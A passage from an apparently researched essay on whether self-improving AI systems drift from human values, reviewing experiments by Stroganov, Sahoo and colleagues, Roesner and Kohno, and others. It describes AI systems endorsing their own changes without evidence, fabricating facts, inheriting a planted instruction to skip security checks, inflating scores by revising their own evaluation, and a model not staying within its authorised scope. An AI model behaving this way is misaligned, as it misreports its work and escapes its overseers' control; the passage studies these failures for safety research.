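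GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. Its choice changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, which Stroganov takes as a sign that its rewriting had no effect on its answers. It could also mean that GPT-4o is a poor judge, since a judge that always picked the first answer would produce the same row of the table however much the answers differed. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit shows only whether a model can perceive a difference in its own answers, so an independent judge would have helped.

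These models were overconfident about their changes. Stroganov searched 631 of their explanations and test notes and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. An AI that creates a successor needs to know whether the successor is better or worse, but GPT-5.1 approved changes that it tended to reject when it didn't know which version was new. This is a problem for the endorsement test, since an agent may approve of its successor partly because it believes that newer is better.

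The audit compared the quality of answers to questions the models had written themselves, mostly ordinary requests for help. It wasn't designed to test whether a new version had different priorities.

### An index of drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to detect drift while a system improves itself. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks: 63 programming problems, 63 questions that test for common misconceptions, and 63 mathematics problems. Each task went through up to 20 improvement cycles. The cycles could stop if results levelled off, earlier gains seemed likely to be lost, the model broke all its rules, or the output had drifted too far.

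They measure drift with the Goal Drift Index, which combines four kinds of change in the model's output. Semantic drift is a change in meaning, lexical drift a change in vocabulary, structural drift a change in format, and distributional drift a shift in the output's statistical properties. If the index is a simple weighted sum, it is

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

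The weights came from a small calibration run, in which people labelled examples of drift and a statistical model found the weights that best matched their labels. The main experiments used 0.44 as the threshold for too much drift.

| Tasks | Score at the start | Score at the end | Average drift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |
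| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |

The scores improved in all three areas, and average drift stayed below the threshold. The model broke none of the rules for programming and mathematics. On the truthfulness tasks it broke rules 170 times, including 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence.

It's hard to know how much of this is due to the safeguards. Sahoo and colleagues say their framework prevented catastrophic alignment failures, but their main results compare the start of each task with its end, not runs with and without safeguards. Perhaps nothing catastrophic would have happened without them. The paper also contradicts itself. In one place it says that 27.5% of tasks settled within 20 cycles, and in another 91.5%. It reports 3,780 cycles in total, which is what 189 tasks would need if each ran for all 20, although most supposedly settled after about nine.

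The index measures changes in output, which may have little to do with values. When a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, the meaning of its output changes, so the index should rise. But a harmful change can look small. Suppose a library's AI changes "we will not share your records" to "we will share your records". The format is the same and only one word is missing. If each component runs from 0 to 1, semantic drift can add at most 0.38 to the index, so the reversal could stay under the threshold of 0.44 unless the other components also rose. The separate rules might catch it, but only if someone had written one about records.

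The truthfulness results are better evidence about alignment, since almost everyone considers inventing facts bad behaviour. They also show the smallest gain of the three, only 3.8%. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent may encourage fabrication. If so, a system that improved itself mainly on tasks with clear right answers could get much better at those tasks while hardly becoming more truthful.

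### Experiments that measured behaviour

In Roesner and Kohno's experiment on self-improving agents, contaminated tasks produced an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction, and it caused harm on other tasks too. Pu and colleagues report that later versions also wrote insecure code for harmless tasks not used in the improvement process. This is a clear case of one bad change passing to later versions, though it began with an attack rather than ordinary copying errors.

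Less dramatic changes can also do damage. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that harmless additional training and accumulated experience can weaken a system's safety, and that a growing collection of skills can make an agent worse at its tasks. They also cite work by Song and colleagues in which the score used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell. Moser and colleagues had shown mathematically that this could happen.

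Scores become even harder to trust when a system can revise its own evaluation. For example, suppose a library's AI is scored on the number of borrowed books that people read. If it began to count unread books too, its score could rise from 60 to 90 while the number of borrowed books that people read fell from 60 to 40. Someone who saw only the scores would think the library had improved by half.

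The stable reference tests that Pu and colleagues recommend would reveal the decline. To find out whether a new improvement method is better, they also suggest running paired continuations with equal budgets, so that a difference in results doesn't just reflect extra computing power. They find that studies of systems that revise their improvement methods have focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety requirements and human control survive. There is even less evidence that people can repair a flaw across several successors.

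A newer and presumably more capable model can also fall short of its developer's alignment standard without having changed itself. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This isn't evidence of value drift through self-improvement, because OpenAI's researchers trained the model and nothing in the reports traces the problem to values that it inherited, or failed to inherit, from an AI that helped to build it.

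### Why none of these experiments could find a ceiling

To look for a ceiling, researchers would have to fix a standard for human values in advance, let several different designs improve themselves for many steps, and measure the remaining error each time. They would then repeat the experiment with better copying and more correction. If the error kept shrinking, that would be evidence against a ceiling. There would be some evidence for one if the error levelled off at the same positive value whatever they tried, though a better method might still reduce it.

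Nobody seems to have done this. Most existing experiments change a system's instructions or tools, and those that change its weights cover only a few steps. The subliminal learning experiments with numbers followed one transfer from teacher to student, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers corrected each model once. The table also includes ReSI, which compares each retrained model with the first, and Ying and colleagues' study of bidding agents, because both measured behaviour after a self-directed change.

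| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Steps | Could it detect a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | System prompts | Stated values, stopping, and the model's own preference between answers | Up to 20 versions, and 101 in one run | No: it had no outside standard, and the weights stayed the same |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The output on each task | Task scores, broken rules and changes in output | Up to 20 cycles | No: the index doesn't measure distance from human values |
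| Roesner and Kohno | A task agent and the procedure for improving it | Insecure code in later versions | Several versions | No: it followed one flaw that the researchers had induced |
| ReSI | Weights | Safety, following instructions and complying with harmless requests | One to three accepted rounds | No: it covered too few steps |
| Ying and colleagues | The agents' instructions | False claims and win rates | One revision | No: a single step can't reveal a long-run limit |
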